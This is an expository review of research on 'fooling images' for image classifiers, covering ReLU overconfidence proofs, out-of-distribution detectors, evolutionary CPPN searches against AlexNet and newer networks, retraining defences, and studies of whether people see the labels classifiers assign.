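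Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks of ReLU nodes. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now multiply all the values in a picture $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the scaled picture can't leave one and come back to it later, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the score of label $k$ is

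$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The lead of the highest score over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two labels have identical $v_k$. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger.

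In a ReLU network without added constants (biases), the effect begins immediately, because doubling the input doubles every score. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and one score is 8 higher than the rest, which are all equal. The confidence is $e^8/(e^8 + 999)$, or about 75%. If we measure pixel values from mid-grey, doubling them doubles the picture's contrast, which raises the lead to 16 and the confidence to about 99.99%. Halving the original contrast lowers the confidence to about 5%. The shapes and the top label are the same in all three pictures.

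Some classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that, far from the data, a network whose scores are sums of bell-shaped functions around the training images assigns nearly equal confidence to every label. Their ReLU theorem does not cover networks that rescale their features between layers, as vision transformers do.

The main objection is that pixel values are bounded. A picture can't get brighter than white, so $\alpha$ can't increase indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. In the worked example, a picture whose values run from 0.25 to 0.75 allows only one doubling of contrast, but that was enough to turn moderate confidence into near certainty. A program that stretches CPPN pictures to full contrast could therefore raise a classifier's confidence without changing any of the shapes.

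Hein and colleagues also tested images whose pixel values were all within the allowed range. For each of four classifiers trained on small images, they scaled up pictures of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped every out-of-range value to the nearest allowed one. The confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% to 99.9% of the pictures, depending on the classifier. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because clipping changes the picture. At a scaling factor of 8.1, which is typical for the CIFAR-10 classifier, clipping makes about 88% of the values fully bright. The pictures were also selected using the classifier's own response, since that determined how much they were scaled.

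Their results on unselected pictures are more relevant to random CPPNs. They blurred noise slightly to give it some spatial coherence, then stretched it to full contrast. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 82.5% on these pictures, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. Training it to give all ten labels equal probability on such noise reduced the figure to 10%, the lowest possible. But a search among small changes to the noise found pictures with an average confidence of 98.5%. Adding pictures found this way to the training lowered that figure to 11%, but average confidence on photographs from the related collection CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%. High confidence on meaningless patterns is therefore avoidable, though training on one kind of unfamiliar picture may do little to lower confidence on another.

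### How detectors do on patterns and textures

Out-of-distribution detectors are more elaborate versions of the rejection rule. Many use the network's features as well as its scores. Researchers usually report the share of unfamiliar pictures a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

The best detectors now do well on simple synthetic pictures. Müller and Hein used the 17 synthetic checks from Bitterwolf and colleagues, each of which a detector fails if it accepts at least 10% of one kind of picture. Three strong classifiers failed 5, 10 and 14 of the checks with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, but none with rescaled features.

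One of the checks, horizontal stripes, resembles the output of a single sine node. In the original 2023 tests, a confidence threshold on a classifier trained only on ImageNet accepted 60.5% of the stripes but 0.8% of a smooth kind of noise. With a vision transformer trained on a larger collection, the same rule accepted 0.2% of the stripes. A detector's performance on "CPPN pictures" is therefore likely to depend on which ones the sampler tends to produce. *ICONIC-444* (2026) provides a wider set of checks, with 500 pictures for each of 25 synthetic types, including stripes, blobs and smooth colour.

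Photographs of textures are another useful comparison, because they show patterns, often without an obvious object. The standard collection, Textures, has 5,640 images in 47 categories such as striped, dotted and cracked, according to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026). The ResNet-50 figures below come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the ConvNeXtV2 figures from Müller and Hein, and the EVA02 figure from Rozumnyi and colleagues. The last row is from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which adds extra names as NegLabel does.

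| Model | Rule | Textures accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Confidence threshold | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Best of eight listed rules | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Confidence threshold | 47.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Mahalanobis distance, rescaled features | 26.5% |
| EVA02-L | Best of 21 rules | 21.2% |
| Vision-language model | Extra names | 18.2% |

The lowest figures may be about as low as they should be. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 images from Textures and found ImageNet objects in 25.6% of them, or 20% after removing the four categories that match ImageNet classes. A perfect detector would accept those images, so a detector that accepts about 20% may be making few real errors.

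The same problem affects a result from Li, Lu and colleagues. On the "striped" category, every detector they tested that used only the classifier's scores did about as badly as guessing. They conclude that classifiers can be confident about images that belong to no known class. But Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Stripes generated by a CPPN would make a cleaner test because they contain no animal.

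Unlisted objects that closely resemble listed ones are also much harder to reject than textures. The vision-language detector in the last row accepted 60.9% of the photographs that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked for ImageNet objects, and the best rule for EVA02-L accepted 65% of the 655 images from Rozumnyi and colleagues.

Nguyen and colleagues tried training a classifier with an extra class for everything else, using evolved CPPN pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this approach works only for things similar to the examples in the extra class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

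Detectors fitted to samples of unfamiliar images have the same weakness. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested such detectors on new images from a dataset used in the fitting, and then on a dataset left out of it. They measured how often a familiar image scored as more familiar than an unfamiliar one:

| Familiar images | No fitting | Fitted, same dataset | Fitted, dataset left out |
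|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The fitted detectors in this comparison apply a linear rule to the network's features. Most of their apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset, and for CIFAR-100 they did worse on a new dataset than a detector with no fitting. A detector fitted to CPPN pictures could similarly learn to recognise the look of CPPNs, so a fair test would use pictures from a different source, such as dead-leaves images or Perlin noise.

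## Image classifiers and evolved patterns

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve pictures that people would recognise. Visitors to Picbreeder had already bred faces, fish and cars by selecting images, so it seemed plausible that a classifier could do the selecting and produce, for example, a starfish. The search mostly produced patterns that people did not recognise as any object on the label list, but AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled many of them with near certainty. The researchers called such pictures fooling images.

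The version of AlexNet used in the 2015 study mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet's test photographs, so the study's numbers are mainly of historical interest. The method is still worth understanding because Gupta and colleagues repeated it ten years later on two newer networks, and their results change how the original ones should be read.

### A search over 1,000 labels at once

The search used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate found so far in each of many categories. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates it with robots. A user picks features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. The algorithm then looks for the fastest robot in every combination of ranges, so it might return a tall, light robot and a short, heavy one.

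For pictures, the categories are ImageNet's 1,000 labels and the score is AlexNet's confidence:

1. Generate random CPPNs with no nodes between inputs and outputs, and draw a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels from each.
2. Run each picture through AlexNet and record the confidence in all 1,000 labels, averaged over ten crops (five positions and their mirror images).
3. For every label, compare the picture with the best one stored so far, and replace the stored picture if the new one gets higher confidence.
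4. Pick a stored picture at random, mutate a copy of its network and return to step 2.

Suppose a classifier has only three labels, and the pictures stored for "cat", "dog" and "boat" score 30%, 50% and 20% confidence for their own labels. A new picture scores 40%, 5% and 55%. It replaces the stored pictures for "cat" and "boat", where its score is higher, but not the one for "dog". One picture's scores can't add up to more than 100%, so no picture can score above 50% for two labels. As the scores rise, the labels therefore end up with different pictures.

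A robot has only one height and one weight, but a classifier scores each picture for every label, so one picture can compete for all of them. A blob that began as the best "jellyfish" might become the best "lampshade" after a mutation, and later mutations can build on it. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. They cite an experiment in which a shared search reached higher scores than a separate search for each class, but Nguyen and colleagues report, without giving the data, that their results were the same either way. Both reports could be right if separate searches also produce unrecognisable pictures, but with somewhat lower classifier confidence. The shared search certainly needs less computation, because each run of the classifier serves all 1,000 labels.

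Gupta and colleagues count 5,000 generations of 400 pictures in the original search, or two million in total. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report in *Fooling Code*, the page for their program, that the search took about four days on 128 processor cores. Gupta and colleagues needed 2.8 hours on current graphics processors.

### The 2015 results

After 5,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 labels was 88.11%, and many pictures scored above 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%; it was 86.7% for those it labelled correctly and 33.7% for the rest. A confidence threshold therefore could not separate a typical evolved picture from a photograph that AlexNet labelled correctly.

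Nguyen and colleagues ran the same search with a direct encoding, starting from static and mutating each colour value separately. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was only 21.59%, but 45 labels had a picture that was classified with at least 99% confidence and still looked like static.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried both encodings on LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With either encoding, the network's median confidence in the evolved images reached 99.99% within 200 generations. They had suspected that LeNet was fooled because its training set was small, but a network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset was also fooled.

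The paper's gallery of varied examples has an average confidence of 99.12%. The researchers chose these images for display, so the median confidence is a better guide to what the search usually achieved.

### Features, repetition and the dog labels

The evolved patterns contained features of the objects named by their labels. The picture for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, "baseball" had red stitching on white, and "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A search can raise the confidence in a label by producing only features that distinguish it from the other 999, without the rest of the object. Different runs found different patterns for the same label, but within a run, three kinds of lizard often had nearly the same pattern.

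Many of the pictures repeated a motif. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so the repetition could have been a by-product of the encoding with no effect on the classifier. To check, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand and ran the pictures through AlexNet again. In many cases, AlexNet's confidence fell slightly. They conclude that AlexNet relies more on small and medium-sized features than on the overall structure of objects, since a network that had learned what a whole remote control looks like should have been less confident when shown repeated rows of buttons.

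When erasing a motif lowers the classifier's confidence, the size of the drop is a poor measure of the motif's effect, because softmax compresses differences near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 99%, for example, cuts the odds in favour of the label by a factor of about ten. Erasing a motif also changes other things, such as the amount of plain background, so the test is only suggestive.

The search did worst on 130 neighbouring labels (numbers 157 to 286) for dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. AlexNet trained on many more photographs of dogs than of cars, so it may have learned dogs better. It may also divide its confidence among similar labels. A pattern with the features of a Japanese spaniel tends to suit a Blenheim spaniel too, and if five breeds fit equally well, none can get more than 20%.

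Adding up AlexNet's confidence across all the dog labels for each picture would help to separate these explanations. A total near 100% would mean that AlexNet was as wrongly confident about "dog" as about "baseball", and that the individual scores were low because the label list divides dogs into many breeds. A low total would be better evidence that more training photographs made the network harder to fool, and so that larger training sets might help.

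### The same pictures on other networks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether pictures evolved on one network would fool another, as detailed in the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They tested pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, and also tested AlexNet with GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture.

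| Pictures evolved on | Tested on | Same top label | Same label, at least 99% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet with other starting weights | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| LeNet (digits) | LeNet with other starting weights | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | not given |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not given |

The first two rows average both directions. Even 17.3% agreement is far above the 0.1% expected from blind guessing among 1,000 labels. Blind guessing is a weak baseline, though, because two networks trained on the same photographs will probably agree fairly often on any picture with colours and shapes. The experiment did not measure how often they agree on unselected CPPN pictures, which would be a better baseline.

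The second AlexNet was much more likely to repeat the first one's label than its near certainty. When both networks gave the same label, the one used in the search was more confident 96.6% of the time. The search had kept each picture because of its score on that network, and part of that score depended on quirks of the network's weights. The 88.11% figure therefore describes pictures tailored to the AlexNet used in the search, and the same pictures would score lower on almost any other classifier.

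Averaging several networks should help if the quirks of individual networks are part of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search using the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 labels had a picture with a mean confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from every network. The median was 65.2%.

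That median is close to two-thirds, which is the mean when two networks are certain of a label and the third assigns it zero confidence. Since two of the three networks were so similar, the search may often have fooled that pair and failed on GoogLeNet. Each network's separate confidence scores would show whether this happened. The 231 labels show that averaging three networks doesn't prevent fooling, but an ensemble of three more distinct architectures might have done better.

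### The same search in 2025

Gupta and colleagues rebuilt both searches and ran them on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer from 2020). They used the original settings and then a longer search, with 1,000 pictures per generation for 50,000 generations. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 labels:

| Classifier | CPPN, 2 million pictures | CPPN, 50 million | Direct encoding, 8 million | Direct encoding, 50 million |
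|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% |

With the original settings, the AlexNet figures are close to those from 2015. The longer search removes the gap between the encodings. With 50 million pictures each, the direct encoding reached 99.91% on AlexNet, slightly more than the CPPN. A picture therefore does not need coherent structure to fool a classifier. The 2015 gap arose partly because the direct encoding's search was too short, even though it used four times as many pictures as the CPPN's. The CPPN was faster on AlexNet, reaching 90.81% with only two million pictures.

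The mutation schedule for static in the 2015 search probably widened the gap. The search began by changing 10% of a picture's 196,608 colour values and halved that rate every 1,000 generations. By generation 15,000, the average mutation changed 0.6 values, so more than half of the new pictures were exact copies of their parents. In the last thousand generations, about 96% were. The final quarter of the run could therefore add very little, and a search of 50,000 generations would need a slower schedule to benefit from its length.

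On ViT-B/16, the CPPN showed no speed advantage at these budgets. The direct encoding reached 95.08% with eight million pictures, which was higher than the CPPN's result with 50 million. Gupta and colleagues' description of ViT-B/16 as the easiest of the three to fool holds for static but not for CPPN pictures, for which AlexNet had the highest medians at both budgets. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with CPPN pictures and, given the longer search, with static as well. A classifier's rank thus depends on the pictures used, and a fair ranking would also account for each classifier's confidence on ordinary photographs.

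Gupta and colleagues also report the share of labels for which the attack succeeded. This measure doesn't require high confidence, and many of the successes are closer to forced guesses than to confident errors. For static on AlexNet with the original settings, the attack succeeded for 65.4% of labels, but the median confidence was 25.89%. For CPPN pictures on ResNet-50, it succeeded for 87%, with a median confidence of 51.62%.

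Their own method, SPOOF, starts from a black picture and repeatedly changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeping the change if the confidence in the target label rises. It uses neither CPPNs nor a population. After 50,000 attempts per label, median confidence was 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, with less than 4% of the pixels changed. The mean on AlexNet was only 75.42%, however, so the lower-scoring half of the labels averaged little more than 50%.

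SPOOF shows even more clearly than the evolved static that a classifier can be nearly certain about a picture with no visible shapes. Finding CPPN pictures that fool a classifier is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier has a specific problem with CPPN pictures. Their main advantage for a tester is that people can interpret them. Red stitching on a white background, for example, suggests what AlexNet associates with baseballs, which a few hundred scattered dots would not.

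### Retraining with a class for fooling images

An obvious remedy is to show the classifier its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues collected evolved CPPN pictures, added them to the training set under a new "fooling images" label, trained a new network and repeated the search against it. Gupta and colleagues did something similar, but changed only the last layer of each network. The medians for CPPN pictures were:

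| Network | Part retrained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (2015) | Whole network | 99.99% | 97.42% |
| AlexNet (2015) | Whole network | 88.1% | 11.7% |
| AlexNet (2025) | Last layer | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| ResNet-50 (2025) | Last layer | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ViT-B/16 (2025) | Last layer | 79.48% | 75.42% |

Nguyen and colleagues trained 15 networks in sequence on digits, each with fooling images from all its predecessors. The median confidence fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but rose again each time and was 99.15% for the last. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

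Retraining worked much better on ImageNet than on handwritten digits. The new class had 9,000 CPPN pictures, about seven times as many as a normal class, and retraining did not help without this imbalance. The new network took about ten days to train and was just as accurate on photographs as the old one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, since a handwritten digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background.

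The two AlexNet rows are the best comparison between the studies because the architecture and search budget were the same and the number of fooling images was similar (10,000 for training in 2025). The most important known difference is how much of the network could change. Training a whole network lets its early layers develop new features, such as ones that detect gradients smoother than those in photographs. Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, which may not separate CPPN pictures from photographs well enough to prevent a search from finding more fooling images.

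A network's existing features are sometimes sufficient to resist evolved static. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on such images, its median confidence on new static fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, even with the longer search. The same retraining barely changed the medians for AlexNet (99.91% to 99.72%) and ViT-B/16 (99.49% to 99.95%). SPOOF also reached medians above 97% on all three retrained networks, though with three times as many attempts as before.

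Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining "offers no meaningful resilience". Their experiments support this for most combinations of network and attack when only the last layer changes. They don't show whether training all of ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 with a class of CPPN pictures would work, as it did for AlexNet in 2015.

The evidence for the 2015 success may also be weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues measured the 11.7% with the original search, but a longer search on an ordinary AlexNet raised the median for static from 25.89% to 99.91%. Training the whole network may therefore have prevented fooling for most labels, or only slowed it. They also did only one round of retraining on ImageNet, while the digit networks went through many, during which the median fell and then recovered.

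### Caution or a style

Nguyen and colleagues tested what the retrained AlexNet had learned by giving it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. The network classified 45 of them (64%) as "fooling images", although it had never trained on CPPN pictures like these. The researchers take this to mean that it had learned features common to CPPN pictures in general.

Learning to recognise a style is different from learning caution. A cautious classifier would become less confident about any image unlike its training photographs, however it was made, but would still recognise a clear picture of a butterfly. Before retraining, AlexNet's top label for a Picbreeder picture was often related to the name its breeder had given it. For many of these pictures, retraining may have replaced a reasonable label for the subject with a label for the technique.

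The makeup of the new class would have encouraged the model to learn the style of CPPN images. Half of the pictures in the class came from the first generation of each search, before selection had much effect, and they had little in common with the evolved pictures except that CPPNs had generated both.

The retrained network mislabelled 42.6% of the 50,000 test photographs, but only 41.0% of a test set that also contained 2,000 fooling images. These figures imply an error rate of about 1% on the fooling images, and no more than 4% after allowing for rounding. The network therefore recognised nearly all the CPPN images from the same source as those used in retraining, but only 64% of those that people had bred. The second figure comes from a sample of only 70 images, but its margin of error is about 11 points, which is too small to explain the difference.

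This also helps explain the fall to 11.7%. Every picture in the new search came from a CPPN, so a network that recognises the style can assign most of its probability to the extra class, leaving little for the other 1,000. The result is useful for someone who expects CPPN pictures, but it gives little evidence of how the network would respond to static or a few bright dots. Repeating the search on the same network with a direct encoding would have been a better test of whether it gives low confidence to unfamiliar images in general.

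Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried a defence that is closer to caution because it requires no training on fooling images. Their method, OpenMax, uses the pattern of AlexNet's scores over all 1,000 labels. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also gets fairly high scores for other sharks, whales and large fish. A search that raises only the hammerhead score tends to produce an image whose scores for these related labels differ from a real photograph's. OpenMax measures how far an image's scores are from the average for its leading labels. If the distance is unusually large, it moves part of those labels' scores to a new label, "unknown".

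Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs of objects not on AlexNet's list of categories, and 15,000 of the 2015 fooling images, which included some made without CPPNs. OpenMax handled 9,847 more of the 80,000 images correctly than plain AlexNet did, and 3,450 more than AlexNet with the best confidence threshold. These totals don't separate the fooling images from the unlisted objects, although Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax was especially good at rejecting the fooling images.

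However, the fooling images had been evolved to fool plain AlexNet, not to get past OpenMax. A new search could use the OpenMax probability as its score and favour patterns that also raise the related labels. Bendale and Boult expect this to be much harder, and hope that any picture that meets so many constraints would also look right to people. That is possible, but the digit experiments give some reason for doubt, because the search kept finding new patterns whenever it ran against the improved network.

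### Unselected pictures and newer classifiers

No one appears to have published measurements of an image classifier's confidence on unselected CPPN pictures. All the medians for CPPN pictures in both studies come from searches, so they don't measure a failure rate. The omission is odd, because every such search begins by running random CPPNs through the classifier. Saving the highest confidence for each of those pictures, before any selection, would give a first estimate without extra computation. That estimate would apply only to very simple pictures, since the starting networks have no hidden nodes. A broader one would need random networks of several sizes.

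The randomly bred pictures of Earle and colleagues don't fill the gap, because a vision-language model scored them. The closest results for classifiers come from the horizontal stripes of Bitterwolf and colleagues. A ConvNeXt, a convolutional network newer than ViT-B/16, accepted 60.5% of the stripes, while a version first trained on a larger collection accepted only 13.5%. The rate for CPPN pictures may depend just as much on the training data, but it would have to be measured directly.

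Nobody seems to have published a CPPN search against a classifier newer than ViT-B/16. Other kinds of search can fool some models that match images with text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) found single images that CLIP matches strongly with many different texts, even though people see no connection. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require a fixed list of labels. Some of the searches used gradients, and others used only the model's outputs. It is not known whether a CPPN could produce such an image.

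Part of the gap would be easy to fill. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fooling* downloads the final CPPN pictures from ten runs of the original search, 1,000 per run, in a form that other classifiers can use directly. Testing a newer classifier on these pictures would show how well patterns tailored to AlexNet carry over to it. Low confidence would not mean that the newer classifier could withstand a search run against it, and if it was trained on images from the web, its training data may already include some of the pictures.

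## Whether people see what the classifiers report

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that it is possible to produce fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they relied on their own judgement of what people would recognise. Whether people recognise a picture depends on how a tester asks:

- **Free naming:** the person says what the picture shows, without any suggestions.
- **Choosing among labels:** the person picks the label that fits best from a list.
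- **Agreeing once told:** the person learns the classifier's label and judges whether the picture fits it.

People may not name what a classifier reports in a picture, but still recognise it once they know the label. AlexNet labelled one evolved picture "crossword puzzle". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests that a person might describe it as vertical bars with black, white and grey segments on a swirling background. Few people would call it a crossword unprompted, but the label makes sense of the segments. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that some pictures become recognisable with the label, including those of a digital clock, a bagel and a strawberry.

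The easiest test to pass is telling people the classifier's label and asking whether they agree, because people are suggestible. A fair version would also give some people a wrong label and count how many accept it. Asking people to name the image freely can underestimate what they see. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a study of synthetic speech made to fool machines, point out that much of what people perceive is incomplete or unavailable for explicit report. Asking people to choose from a list of labels comes closest to what a classifier does, but the result depends heavily on which other labels are on the list.

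### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested people on 48 of the CPPN pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. They recruited 200 people online for each experiment and kept 161 to 185 after excluding those who quit early or clicked through too fast.

In the first experiment, each person saw a picture with two labels, AlexNet's and a foil (a wrong label, drawn at random from those of the other 47 pictures). Participants were told that a machine had labelled the picture and were asked which label it had given. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They preferred it for 45 of the 48 pictures, and 98% of the participants did better than chance.

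A random foil can be easy to reject. A golden blob, for example, looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel simply because of its colour. The second experiment therefore replaced the random foil with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the golden blob. In this experiment, 91% of participants did better than chance, and people preferred the first choice for 71% of the pictures. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the pictures than superficial similarities like colour.

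In two further experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once. When they were told to think like the machine, 88% did better than chance, and AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance. When they were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, 90% did better than chance. The agreement therefore didn't depend on people imagining how a machine would answer.

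Zhou and Firestone's strongest conclusion is that "human and machine classification of adversarial images are robustly related". They suggest that the images share core visual features with the objects named by the labels, and that people and machines both use those features. If so, fooling images are much weaker evidence that machine vision is alien to ours. They also conjecture that the relationship will hold for future attacks if people can see the pattern, it fools several systems, and those systems match people on ordinary images.

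Zhou and Firestone think the evolved pictures resemble bagels and pinwheels in the way a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. They do not claim that people would recognise most of the pictures spontaneously. An ImageNet classifier's output cannot represent the difference between looking like an object and appearing to be one.

### How large the agreement is

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and added five experiments of their own. They point out that the 88% figure counts everyone who beat chance, however narrowly. Someone who guesses on 48 pictures with 48 labels matches AlexNet once on average, so two matches were enough. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this measure, even blindfolded participants would score about 45%:

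$$P(\text{two or more matches}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{one match}) = 26.4\% + \tfrac{1}{2}(37.2\%) \approx 45\%$$

The average participant matched AlexNet on about five of the 48 pictures, or 10%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the pictures.

The table below gives the average agreement, $a$, and the rate expected from guessing, $c$. The last column is $(a - c)/(1 - c)$, the share of pictures that people would need to recognise to reach $a$ if they guessed on the rest. The last two rows come from an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues that used ten of the 48 pictures.

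| Labels offered | Average agreement | Guessing | Implied share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label and one random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| AlexNet's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| All 48, "think like a machine" | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| All 48, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| AlexNet's label and three random foils | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| AlexNet's label and three competing labels | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

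If people were recognising objects, the last column would stay about the same whatever the other labels were. Its fall from 48% to 8% suggests that people mostly used the pictures to rule labels out. Suppose colour and texture narrow the 48 labels to ten, including AlexNet's, and a person picks one of the ten at random. That person will match AlexNet 10% of the time with the full list but 90% of the time with a single random foil, because the foil is usually not among the ten. The actual figure with a single foil is lower, at 74%, presumably because some pictures contain few clues or misleading ones. The reanalysis also fits this explanation, since AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity on average.

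The 48-label experiments may understate what people can see. Firestone reviewed an earlier draft of the paper, and the journal published the review with Dujmović and colleagues' replies. Firestone points out that participants often answered within a few seconds, too fast to have read all 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues reply that they concentrated on these experiments because a long list comes closest to the classifier's task.

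Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One evolved picture labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, but Dujmović and colleagues put agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures. Firestone counts only nine below chance. The larger count seems to include pictures whose agreement was above chance, but not by a statistically significant amount. AlexNet's label was the most popular answer for 12 pictures when people tried to think like a machine, and for 10 when they said what they saw. If people's answers were unrelated to AlexNet's labels, we would expect about one such picture.

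The two sides agree that people match AlexNet more often than chance on these pictures. In his review, Firestone defends counting the people who beat chance with an analogy to a diet trial, where if 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet can't be totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small. According to the review, Zhou and Firestone only wanted to refute the phrase "totally unrecognizable", and Nguyen privately agreed that it might have been an overstatement.

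Dujmović and colleagues reply that the original claim was only that such pictures can be produced, which is still true. They add that Zhou and Firestone claimed much more than that a phrase was wrong when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement". The diet comparison supports the modest conclusion that many of the pictures contain visible clues to their labels, but not the stronger one, which depends on how large the agreement is and what produces it.

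### Competing labels

To find out what produces the agreement, Dujmović and colleagues varied the alternative labels for ten pictures. Half of the 200 participants chose between AlexNet's label and three random ones. The other half chose between AlexNet's label and three competing ones. For example, AlexNet labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also involve an orange curve. Agreement with AlexNet was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competing ones.

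The network had assigned more than 99% confidence to its label for each picture, with all of those labels available. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that features that let the network single out one label only help people narrow down the options. This also weakens the "pretzel" experiment, because a network's second choice has less than 1% confidence when its first has more than 99%, and it need not be the label that people find most tempting.

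Firestone objects that Dujmović and colleagues see images as other people do, so they naturally picked alternative labels that other people would find convincing. Dujmović and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show what would happen with all 1,000 labels. They had excluded close relatives of the correct label, such as "basketball" for a picture labelled "baseball", so that the alternatives wouldn't be chosen too easily.

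Comparing agreement with 25% can also be misleading, because the researchers chose the three alternative labels to fit the picture. If AlexNet's label had nothing to do with the picture, agreement should have been well below 25%. It was 28.5%, so AlexNet's label suited the pictures about as well as the alternatives did. The pictures do resemble the objects AlexNet reports, but they resemble several other things about as much.

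### Different pictures for the same label

If a network classified pictures the way people do, people should agree with its confident labels. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with the five pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for each label. For each of ten labels, 100 people picked the pictures that looked most and least like the named object. New participants then matched each chosen picture to one of four labels, three of which were random. Agreement with the network was far above the chance level of 25% for the most similar pictures and significantly below it for the least similar ones, although the network was equally confident about both. In their replies to the reviewers, the researchers mention two "tile roof" pictures, with agreement of 75% for one and about 17% for the other.

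A gap was to be expected because people had chosen the pictures for their resemblance or lack of it. More interestingly, people preferred random labels to the network's for some pictures, and the network's confidence did not indicate which ones. Firestone replies, correctly, that Zhou and Firestone had predicted a mixture of decipherable and undecipherable pictures, but neither study shows how common each kind is. Zhou and Firestone used pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had selected for display, while this experiment used the two extremes of resemblance. A random sample of the search's final pictures would give a better estimate.

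People agreed with the network less often on pictures evolved to pass as handwritten digits than on those evolved for ImageNet labels, where agreement averaged 26% over both encodings. With ten labels to choose from, they agreed with the network on 13.5% of the CPPN digits and 10.4% of the static ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The small excess for CPPN digits may have little to do with the pictures, because participants generally favoured the answers 0 and 1.

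Dujmović and colleagues also made new static pictures by using gradients to raise a network's confidence. People saw three of these at a time, along with five photographs of the named object, and had to pick the matching picture. They did no better than chance overall, and they did not do significantly better on any single picture. Zhou and Firestone had found that people agreed with the network 29% of the time on eight static pictures from the 2015 search, where guessing would give 12.5%. Some of those eight pictures contain a faint central shape.

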